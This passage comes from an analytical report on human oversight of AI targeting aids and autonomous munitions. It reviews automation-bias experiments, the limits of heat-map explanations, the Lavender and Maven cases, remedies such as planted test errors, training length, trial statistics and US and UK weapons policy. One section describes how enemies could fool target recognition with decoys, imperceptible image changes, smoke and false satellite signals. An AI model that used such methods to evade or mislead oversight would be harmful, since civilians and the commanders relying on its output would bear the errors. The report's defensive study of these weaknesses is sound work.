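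Software may need updating to cope with new camouflage, but the new version has no test record of its own. Assaad and Dorsey note that commercial developers often correct errors through updates after release, which is harder to accept when an error can kill. A reasonable compromise is to test every update on a fixed library of recorded images, including those that older versions got wrong, and to mark anything the library doesn't cover as not tested. The unit should be able to go back to the earlier version.

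A system's purpose can change without a software update. Project Maven, a US military system, began as a tool for analysing video, and its operators' experiments led to its use for targeting. A launch check needs to record which task the engineers tested the software for, because good results in sorting video for analysts are weak evidence that it is fit for choosing what to strike.

Enemy deception is the hardest problem because the enemy looks for cases the warnings miss. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a review of radar recognition, lists jamming and adversarial interference among the things a recogniser must withstand. A good decoy looks like the training pictures, so an input monitor will pass it. Attackers can also make a network mislabel an image by making small changes that people cannot see, and Dario and colleagues class the resulting mistakes among the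 errors that occur on apparently familiar input. Test results are a reliable guide only if mistakes occur about as often in battle as they did in the trial, but an enemy who has captured one of the munitions can find out which paint pattern defeats it and put that pattern on every vehicle.

An enemy might also use smoke to trigger enough warnings to stop a unit from using a weapon that would have worked. False satellite signals could make the software compare the wrong village with the test record and report a match, so the operator still needs landmarks to check the position against.

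### What explanations add

An explanation is meant to show the operator why the software chose a vehicle. A common form is a heat map, which colours the parts of an image that most affected the label. A simple way to make one is to cover each small patch of the image in turn and measure how far the label's score falls. A related technique, LIME, slightly alters the input many times and lists how much each feature contributed to the result. Puscas notes that LIME is popular but sometimes unreliable.

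Heat maps can be useful to engineers. If a map highlights the tyre marks in the snow rather than the vehicle, the network has learned something about the background, and the engineers know which pictures to add before retraining it. They have time to compare hundreds of maps and to test the same vehicle against a different background.

An operator with 19 seconds has one map and no such comparison. If the software mistakes a tractor for a troop carrier because of its tracks, the map will highlight the tracks, just as it would for a real troop carrier. The map shows which part of the picture influenced the label, but not whether the label is right or whether the training pictures included any tractors. An operator might easily take a neat patch of colour on the vehicle as confirmation.

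Puscas's review of the research supports this concern. Explanations can reinforce a mistaken idea of how a system works and persuade people to trust a result that needs further checking. Most visual explanations of machine learning are still intelligible mainly to specialists, and reading them adds work in combat. Puscas also raises the possibility that fully explaining a system would shift all the blame for an error onto the operator. But she reports that telling people how uncertain a system is has improved their performance, including when they had to take over from the machine. The convoy experiments described earlier also had mixed results, and none of this research measured how a soldier would use a heat map in an attack.

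The evidence so far favours giving operators information that could suggest the label is wrong. For the tractor, the screen could show the live picture beside the closest civilian lookalike in the test library, with the note "no snow ploughs in tests". The recording of the attack can include the heat map for engineers to study afterwards.

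## Why do operators accept wrong machine advice, and what reduces it?

The note "no snow ploughs in tests" protects the tractor only if the operator gives it more weight than the label on the screen. Automation bias makes that less likely. It is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what the machine fails to report.

The definition covers two errors. An error of commission is acting on wrong advice, as when an operator lets an attack continue because the software has labelled a tractor as an armoured vehicle. An error of omission is failing to act because the machine gave no alert. For example, if the software draws no box around people sheltering behind a truck, the operator may never look there. A sharper image of the boxed vehicle might prevent the first error, but it would not draw attention to the people behind the truck.

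People also reject correct machine advice, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Making soldiers more suspicious of machines could therefore prevent accidents like those involving the Patriot crews, who believed a wrong classification, but cause others like that of the Vincennes, whose crew overlooked a correct altitude reading.

### Why reliable software is hard to supervise

Suppose an officer reviews 50 recommended targets a day and needs 30 seconds to check each one. If one recommendation in ten is wrong, the officer encounters a mistake about every five minutes of checking. If one in a hundred is wrong, finding a mistake takes about 50 minutes of checking, and on three days out of five there are none to find, so checking soon feels pointless. An officer who caught nine in ten of the first system's mistakes but stops checking the second system lets the same number through, one every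 two days, even though the second system makes a tenth as many.

A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), found that people in experiments made significantly more automation-bias errors when the automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied.

A second problem arises when the machine fails and a person has to take over. Someone who only watches a task loses track of it, which Endsley and Kiris (1995) described as being out of the loop. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues pooled 18 studies in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014). They found that as the machine did more of the work, routine performance improved and workload fell, but situation awareness and recovery from failures got worse. The harm was most likely once automation moved from analysing information to selecting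 actions, as a decision aid does when it recommends a target. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict performance in complex real systems, so the pattern is more useful as a warning to designers than as a forecast for a particular weapon.

### Cummings on missiles and accountability

The engineer Mary Cummings studied this problem in an interface for the US Navy's Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile that controllers can redirect in flight. Tests of a simple prototype retargeting aid revealed a potential for automation bias, and more automation did not necessarily improve the controllers' performance. *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, by Cummings, Boussemart and colleagues, describes a later experiment on planning missile strikes, in which people used the automation significantly more often when they were short of time. Their problem-solving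 strategies did not change significantly, so the increased use alone does not show that they had stopped thinking.

Cummings also argued, in 2004 and again in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006), that an interface can weaken the operator's sense of accountability. She calls such an interface a moral buffer because it distances a person from the consequences of a decision. An officer who presses "approve" beside a recommended target may feel that the software chose it, while the engineers assume that the officer did. Her performance experiments do not test this argument, but it suggests that people might check advice less if they do not feel that the decision is theirs.

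### What volunteers did with wrong advice

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by features such as the shape of the tail, and practised five times. They then judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds, a teammate described as either an AI or a human analyst then gave an opinion, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could keep their first answer or switch.

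People who knew a moderate amount about AI relied on it most. On a measure combining factual knowledge, familiarity and experience, people with the lowest scores had a 20 percent chance of switching their answer after AI advice. The figure peaked at 25 percent for those with middling scores and fell to 16 percent for those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to overconfidence, arguing that a little knowledge makes people think they understand AI before they have learned its limits.

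This result doesn't show that a short course does harm, though it is uncomfortable for anyone designing a two-day one. Nobody in the experiment received AI training, and people who know a lot about AI differ from others in many ways. The curve also counts every switch, whether the advice was right or wrong, so it measures reliance rather than error. Participants got only about 53 percent of the practice rounds right, when chance would give 50, so they were close to guessing and had good reason to take advice.

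*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) used a task with higher imagined stakes. Participants in a drone simulation saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, every one marked as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark. Participants said from memory which mark it had carried, heard a robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot told participants it could be wrong, and its opinions were random.

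When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their answer in 58.3 percent of cases in the laboratory (135 people) and 67.3 percent online (423 people). Accuracy in the laboratory fell from 72.1 percent initially to 53.8 percent after the robot disagreed, and online it fell from 65.0 to 41.3 percent. Participants who reversed their answer had been less confident initially, at about 49 out of 100 in the laboratory, compared with 66 for those who kept theirs.

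Participants would have struggled to infer that the robot was faulty from how often it disagreed with them, although Holbrook and colleagues suggest they might have done so. The robot disagreed in six of the 12 rounds, and a partner as accurate as the laboratory participants, making independent mistakes, would have disagreed in about five. Nobody gave participants feedback on their performance. The experiment shows how readily unsure people defer to a machine they cannot test. Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task does not resemble real military target identification, where an officer may have live video, other reports and time to ask questions.

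### Cadets, soldiers and radiologists

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 of the earlier civilian volunteers, all 25 or younger and with some university education. In the easier rounds, where a careful look at the aircraft was enough to get the right answer, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 percent of the rounds with AI advice, and civilians in 9.0 percent. Because only about half of that advice was wrong, the estimated rates when it was wrong were about twice as high, at 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians.

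The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser, human or AI, was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in testing. The civilians of the same age made almost no distinction. This gives some support for showing test records to operators, at least those who have learned what testing means.

Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of rounds, which they take as a sign of algorithm aversion. That figure looks inflated because the analysis seems to include rounds in which the cadet already had the right answer and had nothing to change. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four rounds out of nine, there should be about 524 easy rounds with AI advice, and the analysis contains 516, nearly all of them.

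West Point's training may explain the cadets' better results, but the comparison cannot prove it, because the groups differed in other ways. The civilians took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets, and were much worse at recognising the aircraft, with 52 percent right in practice against the cadets' 77 percent. The cadets still did better after a statistical adjustment for practice scores and AI background.

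The largest military study is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), which gave 2,015 Israeli military personnel a replica of a real targeting aid. One of its three researchers describes the results in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike based on information from human intelligence officers than on information from the software, especially if the strike would cause heavy civilian harm. This difference disappeared when the information was more detailed. Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias, but cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

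The result counts against the common assumption that soldiers simply defer to machines. But the study he describes compared two sources of advice, not right advice with wrong. Someone can trust software less than a colleague and still approve most of the mistakes either makes. For the same reason, it is unclear whether the extra detail was an improvement. It made people more willing to follow the software, which helps only when the software is right.

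Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, had 62 US cadets work for three months with either a robot or a human adviser, then gave them a dilemma about sacrificing soldiers or civilians. Thirty cadets changed their answer after the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, and 28 of those 30 changed it again when the adviser recommended the opposite. The robot was about as persuasive as the human. The dilemma had no correct answer, so the changes were not errors, but they suggest that a cadet's stated judgement can move with the latest recommendation. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at two US war colleges and found that their trust in AI depended on a mix of technical, operational and oversight considerations. The survey recorded what officers said they would trust, which is weaker evidence than how they act when the advice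 is wrong.

Professional skill makes people less likely to accept wrong machine advice, but even specialists doing their own job still accept it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among the least experienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among the most experienced. The Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* reports that flight crews given wrong automated cues followed them more often than crews with a paper checklist did, and talked less among themselves before deciding. Having a second person involved in the decision is therefore a weaker safeguard than it seems.

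Studies of civilian volunteers are a reasonable guide to how automation bias works, but they don't reliably predict how often soldiers will show it. Cadets made about half as many errors as the volunteers on the same task. A private with two days' training on a munition may be closer to the volunteers than to the cadets, who had studied both warfare and AI, but that is a guess. The aircraft experiments also left out errors of omission, because participants always gave their own answer before receiving any advice, so they did not test whether a soldier would notice the people behind the truck.

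### Approvals in Gaza and Iran

In April 2024, anonymous Israeli intelligence officers told journalists that the military had used a system called Lavender to list suspected fighters in Gaza, and that officers had approved names after about 20 seconds each. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It said its systems were tools for analysts, who had to examine each target independently.

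The claim has since circulated widely. A reader's comment on Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026) quotes *Black Box Warfare* as giving a figure of more than 37,000 targets in the early weeks and citing reports of approvals "in as little as 20 seconds". War on the Rocks (2026) also describes short reviews but calls the reporting politically contested. Citing a later Washington Post investigation, Kahn and colleagues say the account of decisions made within seconds is probably wrong and attribute the outcome to the confidence levels that Israeli commanders were willing to accept.

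That disagreement affects which remedy would work. If officers approved names without questioning them, though they had the means to, a better interface might have helped. If commanders had decided to accept a certain share of wrong names, the officers were carrying out a policy, and no change to the screen would have corrected it. Even if the figure of 20 seconds were proven, it would not show what the officers had in front of them. They could have been taking a final look at a file that analysts had spent hours preparing, or making the only human check.

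In the 2026 war against Iran, the US Central Command reportedly relied on the Maven Smart System to bring information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days, and US forces struck thousands of targets in a short time. The Bloomberg report that Kahn and colleagues cite for this describes how fast information travelled, not how long anyone examined a target or what the screen showed, so it is not evidence of careless approval. Kahn and colleagues also note that an American corps had earlier used Maven to match, with 20 people, the performance of a targeting cell that needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A smaller staff has fewer people who might notice an error.

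### What reduces automation bias

Operators may accept less wrong advice if they make their own judgement before seeing the machine's. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, a randomised experiment with trainee teachers, supports this remedy in a classroom setting. However, Holbrook's participants also judged first, and they still reversed most of the answers that the robot disputed. A first judgement probably protects people only if they have good grounds for it. It also takes time. The aircraft volunteers had 7 or 10 seconds for theirs, about half of the 19 seconds that the platoon's operator has to stop an attack. For a building on tomorrow's target list, the delay hardly matters. Looking first should also help the officer notice things the machine has failed to mark, because the officer searches the whole picture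 before any boxes direct attention to part of it.

**Showing contrary evidence.** In the student experiments on unmanned vehicles described earlier, a display that included uncertainties helped people reject wrong plans, though it sometimes slowed their decisions. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review that favours designs that make people verify the output themselves. According to the review, both simplistic and mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust.

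A general warning is easier to give but less effective. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, participants classified simple patterns with an AI aid that was always wrong about one type. They got 32 percent of these cases wrong if they had been warned that the aid could err and 35 percent if they had not, compared with 4 percent for people working without the aid. The warning helped more after the aid was switched off, when errors fell to 15 percent with a warning and 24 percent without. A line in a training course saying that AI makes mistakes will therefore do little to reduce errors while operators are using the software.

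It follows from Cummings's argument that requiring officers to state why a target is lawful should help, because they could less easily feel that the software decided. None of the experiments above tested this. The reason should mention something other than the software's label, such as a gun barrel or a scout's report. Giving 50 reasons a day would take about four minutes, at five seconds each. Officers may settle on a stock phrase, so a supervisor would need to read some of the reasons.

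One option is to change the default by hiding the advice until the operator asks for it. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which overtrust fell when people were made to think first. They suggest optional advice and a compulsory pause as similar measures for graver decisions. A weapon's more consequential default is what it does if nobody responds. If the operator's attention lapses, a munition that attacks unless stopped will strike, while one that waits for approval will miss the opportunity. Requiring approval protects civilians when the operator fails to respond, but it doesn't stop the operator from approving a wrong label, and it makes the weapon useless if the link fails.

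**Planting test errors.** A supervisor could slip known mistakes into the list that an officer reviews. This might make the officer check more carefully, though the evidence is indirect and comes from the fact that people check less when automation is always right. If one recommendation in a hundred is wrong, adding four false ones to every hundred raises the share to about one in 20. The officer then meets a mistake roughly every ten minutes of checking instead of every 50, and the extra checks take two minutes per hundred targets. The unit also learns what share of mistakes its officers catch, which it could not otherwise know. The method suits training and target lists prepared in advance, with a safeguard that removes every planted target before the list can reach a weapon. It should not be used in a live attack. It might also make officers reject more good advice, so the unit should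 measure that too.

**Limiting approvals per hour.** A limit of 12 approvals an hour would give an officer five minutes for each target, whereas an officer who spends 20 seconds on each can approve 180. Checking 37,000 names at 20 seconds each would take ten officers less than three eight-hour days. At five minutes each it would take them more than five weeks, and a commander under pressure will feel that delay. The delay is modest when targets are produced more slowly. Shereshevsky uses 50 targets a day to illustrate what AI might generate, and one officer could check that many at five minutes each in just over four hours.

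Limiting shift length may also help. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing in undersea threat detection* found that tired participants became more confident in their false alarms. No limit can ensure that an officer uses the five minutes well, but planted errors could show how long a proper check takes, and the commander could use that time to set the number of checks per hour.

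## Can a simple interface make up for short training?

A commander can give officers more time to work through a target list, but can't give more time to an operator whose munition is 25 seconds from impact. Manufacturers therefore try to make the weapon easier to use. The American company Anduril unveiled its Bolt drones in October 2024. Aviation Today (2024) described the goal as "lessening the amount of thinking required for, and training needed by, an operator". On the armed version, Bolt-M, the soldier draws a box around a target on a touchscreen and chooses the distance at which the drone should follow it. Defence Leaders quotes the argument that such weapons are needed because first-person-view drones require highly skilled pilots, while ground forces need large numbers of munitions that work "without requiring specialized operators".

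For flying, a simple interface can plausibly make up for short training. According to the Ukrainian estimates described earlier, operators using guidance software hit their targets more often than skilled pilots flying by hand, after a lesson that may last half an hour.

Cognitive systems engineers, who study how people and complex machines work together, doubt that this extends to the whole weapon. Puscas cites Hollnagel and Woods, and the US Army researchers John Hawley and Anna Mares, for the view that a simple screen hides complexity from the user without reducing it. How a munition can fail depends on its software and sensors, the terrain and the enemy. Taking items off the screen changes none of these and may remove the clue that something has gone wrong.

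Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, gives an example from the loss of the F/A-18 over Iraq. After the Tornado shootdown, Patriot units had put their launchers on standby so that the system could not fire before someone took a second look. When a false missile track appeared, the officer directing the battalion ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer only wanted to prepare, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so making a launcher ready amounted to an order to fire. The control was very simple, but the officer either did not know or did not remember what it would do.

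Both sides of this dispute oppose crowded screens. Hawley and Swehla (2018), in *The New Equipment is Here, Now Comes the Hard Part*, studied Army command posts during exercises and report that one general could take in the situation from a well-laid-out board in under 30 seconds, but not as readily from the new digital displays. Simple displays can therefore work very well for somebody who already knows what to look for. Hawley and Swehla adopt the design writer Donald Norman's view that designers must tame complexity and users must take the time to learn the rest.

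Better design can even create new training needs. Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes Weapon Safe, a change that made Patriot operators consent explicitly to each engagement. It was a sensible fix for the launcher problem, but it altered how crews used the system, so they needed new procedures and more training.

Much of this evidence comes from Hawley and his colleagues and concerns one large air-defence system. A small munition has fewer modes and a smaller crew, so its operator has less to learn. But it also works close to the ground among civilians, where its software has more chances to be wrong.

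### Working the controls and predicting failure

The two sides are partly talking about different skills, operating the drone and predicting its mistakes. According to The Decoder, Anduril says Bolt-M can keep tracking a target that is hidden from view. Suppose a truck drives behind a barn and a similar truck comes out. A soldier can learn in minutes to draw the box around a target and still not know whether the drone will follow the wrong truck. A soldier who can predict that it might make this mistake will watch the far side of the barn.

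Ordinary military courses often test only whether trainees can operate the equipment. Hawley and Swehla found that the Army's training on new equipment concentrated on operating it, which was not enough to prepare soldiers to use it well on the job. In *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (2006), Hawley, Mares and Giammanco warn that a trainee could pass every separate task and still be "clueless" about fighting the air battle. The Army's inquiry into the 2003 shootdowns called Patriot too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

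A simple interface can also slow an operator's learning. Hawley and colleagues report the psychologist Gary Klein's argument that when software filters information, experts can no longer find the cues they rely on, beginners never see enough raw information to become experts, and everyone gets used to waiting for the machine. If the platoon's screen showed only confirmed targets, its operator would never see the tractors that the software nearly misclassified as troop carriers. The sparse screen proposed earlier makes sense for the last 19 seconds of an attack, but in training the operator should see everything the software evaluated.

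### What a non-specialist has to learn

An operator needs a working picture of the system, which psychologists call a mental model. For the platoon's munition, this covers what the software looks for, what it ignores, what each mode permits and what happens when the link fails, but it need not include how a neural network learns. Operators who don't get this picture from the course will form their own, which may be wrong. Puscas describes early studies of automated cars in which crashes happened because drivers thought the car was doing more of the driving than it was. A soldier could make the same mistake by wrongly believing that the munition needs approval before it attacks.

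The operator also has to know how the weapon typically fails. Lee and See (2004), whom Hawley and colleagues cite, recommend teaching how reliable the automation should be, why it goes wrong, and which conditions of use make it perform worse. The platoon might learn that the software identifies targets mainly by outline, that it can misidentify tracked farm vehicles, and that nobody has tested it in snow. Somebody has to get this information from the manufacturer, and an expert whom Puscas interviewed said engineers like to show where a system works best and find it harder to be open about its weaknesses.

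Finally, the operator must know when to refuse a launch or stop an attack. The rules should refer to things soldiers can see, because "use your judgement" is too vague for someone with two days' training. For example, soldiers should not launch if the test record leaves out the current season or software version, and they should stop the attack if they cannot point to something military about the vehicle other than its label. Hawley and colleagues also cite a finding by Wickens, Dixon and Ambinder (2005) that automation less than 75 percent reliable is worse than none. Half the flagged vehicles on the road described earlier were civilian, so the alarms there would fall well short of 75 percent. The threshold may differ for munitions, but operators should be told that the aid stops helping below some level of reliability.

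### Drills, simulators and updates

Lectures teach people about a weapon, but they need practice to learn to stop it. Hawley and colleagues recommend deliberate practice, in which a coach picks a specific skill, watches the trainee attempt it and gives immediate feedback. An instructor could play a recorded search in which the software labels a tractor as a troop carrier and give the trainee 19 seconds to respond. Afterwards the two would go back to the frame where the tractor's plough became visible, then try a different vehicle. Trainees learn much less from playing through scenarios without a coach.

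The failures in drills have to vary, because if every drill contains the same tractor, trainees learn to spot that tractor. The Army added incidents like those of 2003 to Patriot training, but Hawley reports that crews still made similar errors during tests of new software, especially when events departed from the script. Klein and Pierce (2001) found that routine military courses that drill a fixed routine and steer trainees away from mistakes tend to produce people who cannot adapt.

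Simulators let an operator face dozens of failures in a day without firing anything. They cannot reproduce a fault that nobody has discovered, and extreme situations, where a person's intervention matters most, are the hardest to simulate. Spending more on realism may not help much. Hawley writes in Armed Forces Journal that over 50 years of US military research has often found that how the training is designed matters more than how realistic the simulator is. His team tried deliberate practice with an operational Patriot unit and got good results. Units could then acquire the extra training equipment, but the Army did little to change how it taught.

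The weapon itself may be a poor training tool, because its automation does the work for beginners from the first day. On a manual system, they start with easy cases and progress to harder ones. Hawley and colleagues leave open whether trainees should begin on something less automated. This would be easy for the platoon to try, since an instructor could turn off the labels and have trainees classify the vehicles themselves for the first morning.

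Operators also need retraining after software updates, partly because, as Puscas notes, people with a new interface tend to fall back on what they learned on the old one. Each update should come with a short list of changed behaviour and a set of recorded cases, including some that the new version gets wrong and the old one got right. Twenty clips of a minute each would take less than half an hour. A unit that cannot spare the time could stay on the old version until it can.

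### How long judgement takes to learn, and how it fades

Norman estimates that a beginner in any complex activity needs at least 5,000 hours of practice, or about two years of full-time work, to become an entry-level expert. Hawley and colleagues use this estimate, while Ericsson and Charness (1994) put the figure at 10,000 hours. A two-day course of 16 hours is about 0.3% of the lower estimate.

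Real courses for comparable jobs fall between these extremes. In the mid-2000s, an American officer could qualify to control Patriot engagements after about eight months. An enlisted soldier could qualify after about nine, but more than half of the soldier's classroom course covered maintenance. Israeli Patriot officers needed at least 31 months. American air traffic controllers on long-distance routes needed 28 to 40 months, most of it as apprentices at their own centre. A controller who moved to another centre had to start the apprenticeship again, although experienced people could finish it faster. The platoon has had no retraining for its move from summer fields to a snowy village.

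These figures measure how long people trained, and Hawley and colleagues do not claim that the Israeli or air traffic figure is the right one. Those jobs are also broader than the platoon's. An operator who has to recognise five common failures and press one button does not need two years, and might manage with a few days of good drills. But a few days cannot teach the operator to deal with a failure the course left out, which is what the long apprenticeships are for.

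It is harder to say how fast this judgement fades. Hawley writes that the skills for complex automated systems are hard to learn and to retain, and that operators lose basic proficiency as the machine takes over the work, a known problem among pilots who rely heavily on automated flight controls. Facts learned by rote are also hard to retain. These findings don't show how many weeks it takes, but a unit could measure this by testing operators on unfamiliar failures one, three and six months after the course, and then schedule a refresher before scores drop too far. Israel's Patriot force gives its crews periodic hands-on exams and automatically takes anyone who fails off alert duty.

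Units also lose skills when trained people leave. Hawley and Swehla point out that a unit can be ready for combat one day and not the next unless newcomers learn as fast as experienced soldiers leave. If half of a platoon's trained operators leave each year, even a perfect course loses half its effect within a year.

### Three ways to ask less of the operator

If the Army cannot lengthen the course, it can reduce the number of decisions that depend on training, for example by restricting the weapon. Higher command could lock the munition so that it attacks only tanks, only within approved areas and only for five minutes at a time. The operator could tighten these limits but not loosen them. The limits keep working if the link fails or the operator is exhausted.

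Patriot's history shows how much the surroundings matter. Its automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system designed to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley considers near-autonomous operation reasonable for Safeguard, but he thinks the same logic was wrong for Patriot, which operates in crowded lower airspace where objects are much easier to confuse.

Restricting a munition makes it less useful. Covering half an hour in five-minute searches could take six munitions instead of one, and a munition limited to tanks will not attack a troop carrier full of enemy soldiers. An enemy who works out the approved areas can stay outside them. The limits also do not stop the munition from attacking a tractor that looks like a tank inside an approved area. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control*, by a legal adviser at the ICRC, supports limits on targets, time and place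 but insists that earlier choices cannot replace control at the point of use. The user must still understand both the weapon and the surroundings.

Another option is to move the decision up to a better-trained commander. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force took away the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence. The units then had no more friendly-fire incidents, but they also stopped launching missiles altogether. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask permission. Hawley says the rule effectively took Patriot "out of the fight", though luckily Iraq fired no more missiles.

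The main drawback for the platoon is also time. If three platoons each ask the company commander for two approvals an hour, and a proper check takes five minutes, the commander spends half of every hour on them. Moving decisions up also conflicts with mission command, which Hepworth and colleagues describe as trusting subordinates with urgent decisions. Nor does higher rank guarantee better knowledge. According to Hawley and Swehla, results from the Army's combat training centres indicate that commanders often do not understand their newer command systems. Moving the decision up therefore helps only if the commander has also done the failure drills.

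The remaining option is to put a specialist on call, either an engineer who knows the test record or a lawyer who knows the rules on attacks. An engineer could quickly tell the platoon that nobody has tested the munition in snow. But the engineer cannot see the village, and the lawyer probably knows no more about the error rate than the commander does, so a difficult case may need both. Covering one post day and night takes at least five people working 40-hour weeks, not counting leave or illness. The call also needs a radio link, which the enemy may be jamming.

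Units can also become too dependent on specialists. Hawley and Swehla found that losing a few key specialists could seriously reduce what a command post could do. They also warn commanders against leaving the network to communications specialists without clear direction. The same could happen with an engineer if everyone treats "it should work" as approval. Specialists are probably most useful before the battle, when they can help set the area and target limits and answer questions without immediate time pressure.

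The platoon would do best to start with tight limits, because these work without a link or a quick answer. The commander could then relax them for a particular attack after talking to a specialist, if there is time. Someone still has to recognise the tractor on the screen, so the platoon would need the drills with any combination of the three.

### Testing with real users

An army can measure whether a given interface and training course are good enough by having ordinary users operate the weapon, or a good simulator, and counting their dangerous errors. This is difficult because it takes many trials.

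Suppose every trial has the same chance *p* of a dangerous error and the trials are independent. The chance of getting through *n* trials without an error is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians take as the 95 percent upper bound the value of *p* that would make a clean run this long only 5 percent likely:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If 30 soldiers each use the weapon once without a dangerous error, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the error rate is still 9.5 percent, or about one use in ten. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 percent takes 299 trials without an error, or 473 trials if one error occurs.

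A strict test will also reject good designs. A design with a true error rate of 0.5 percent, half the permitted level, has only about a 22 percent chance of completing 299 trials without an error. The Army should therefore plan for a longer test that allows a few errors.

Trials by the same soldier may not be independent. Ten soldiers doing 30 trials each make 300 trials, but a soldier who has misunderstood the stop button will probably get it wrong every time. For misunderstandings of this kind the sample is ten people, and even if all ten understand the button, about a quarter of all operators could still misunderstand it. It is better to test many people a few times each.

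Only trials that give the user a chance to make the error should count. If the software is wrong in one trial out of ten, testers must run 2,990 trials to get 299 useful ones. They could save time by making the software wrong more often, but that would make people more careful than they are in real use.

Tests should involve the ordinary soldiers who will use the weapon and the commanders who will approve their launches. The soldiers should have taken the ordinary course, some of them several months before the test. In TWZ's *Inside Anduril’s Bolt-M Kamikaze Drone Program*, Anduril says it took advice from soldiers, Marines and civilian drone pilots, and had veterans on its staff fly early versions. Such people are valuable while the design is changing, but they know too much to represent beginners in a test.

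Testers should make conditions as bad as they safely can, with cold hands, noise, a delayed picture, a failing link and other orders coming over the radio. The sample should include tired people. Moundalexis (2011), reviewing fatigue research as it applies to the US Navy, reports that lost sleep may especially impair decisions under uncertainty, and that people judge their own alertness badly. Testers should therefore control how much participants sleep rather than rely on asking who feels fit. They should also include long periods of boredom. The general who asked Hawley's laboratory to study the Patriot shootdowns described the crews' problem as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". A 20-minute session full of targets doesn't test how operators react after hours of inactivity.

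Testers must decide what counts as failure before they begin. Dangerous errors should include approving a launch in conditions the weapon cannot handle, letting an attack on a civilian vehicle continue, and pressing stop too late. These should count even if the operator followed the procedure, as the Patriot crews did. Testers should count refusals of good attacks separately, since otherwise a soldier who stopped every attack would get a perfect score. It also helps to pause some trials and ask the operator what the weapon will do next, because an operator who wrongly expects the munition to land harmlessly can still stop the right attack by luck.

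Strictly speaking, a new software version or a redesigned stop control resets the trial count to zero. If users repeat only the trials most likely to be affected by the change, the record given to the commander should show how many of the 299 trials used the version now loaded on the munition.

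## What do weapons policies and legal reviews require of the interface?

An army will run hundreds of trials of a stop button only if it is required to. The requirement could come from a defence ministry's weapons policy or from the lawyers who review a new weapon before soldiers receive it. One such policy, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012, revised January 2023), deals directly with interfaces.

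### "Trained operators" in the US directive

Both versions require the human-machine interface to be "readily understandable to trained operators", to give them feedback on the state of the system, and to give them clear procedures for turning functions on and off. The revision changed the surrounding policy more. The 2012 version required a weapon to complete its attack within a time consistent with the commander's and operator's intentions, or else stop or ask for further input. The 2023 version also applies this to the area of the attack, which gives designers another reason to show where the munition is. Sari (2026), who writes on how autonomous weapons select targets, still cites the January 2023 version, so the clause was apparently still in force in 2026.

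Because the standard refers to "trained operators", whether a screen meets it depends on how much training the operators receive. Soldiers may understand a screen after two weeks of training but not after two hours. If the Army shortens the training course, the screen has to be clearer to meet the same standard, and trials with soldiers who took the longer course no longer show that it is clear enough.

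The clause does not specify how much training is enough. Elsewhere, the directive requires the military services to keep reviewing their training so that operators and commanders understand what the weapon's autonomy can and cannot do in realistic conditions, including when an enemy interferes. Training that covers only the controls would not meet this requirement.

Sari quotes the directive's definition of an operator as a "person who operates a platform or weapon system". The company commander who approves the platoon's launch doesn't fit this definition, so the interface clause doesn't require the summary on the commander's tablet to be understandable. The training requirement does cover the commander.

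The clause also applies to semi-autonomous weapons, such as a drone that flies itself to a vehicle the pilot has picked. It probably does not cover separate decision aids, such as a program that recommends targets to analysts, because they are not themselves weapons, even though automation bias is a danger with them too.

### Britain, Australia and the Political Declaration

British policy covers more people and more software. JSP 936, a 2024 Ministry of Defence directive on dependable AI, puts into practice five ethical principles that the ministry published in 2022. Under one of these, "understanding", the relevant people must appropriately understand an AI system and its outputs, and designers must build in ways of giving them that understanding. The relevant people can include a commander, and the system can be a decision aid. But the project team has to decide how much understanding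 is appropriate, and a team that is behind schedule has a motive to require little.

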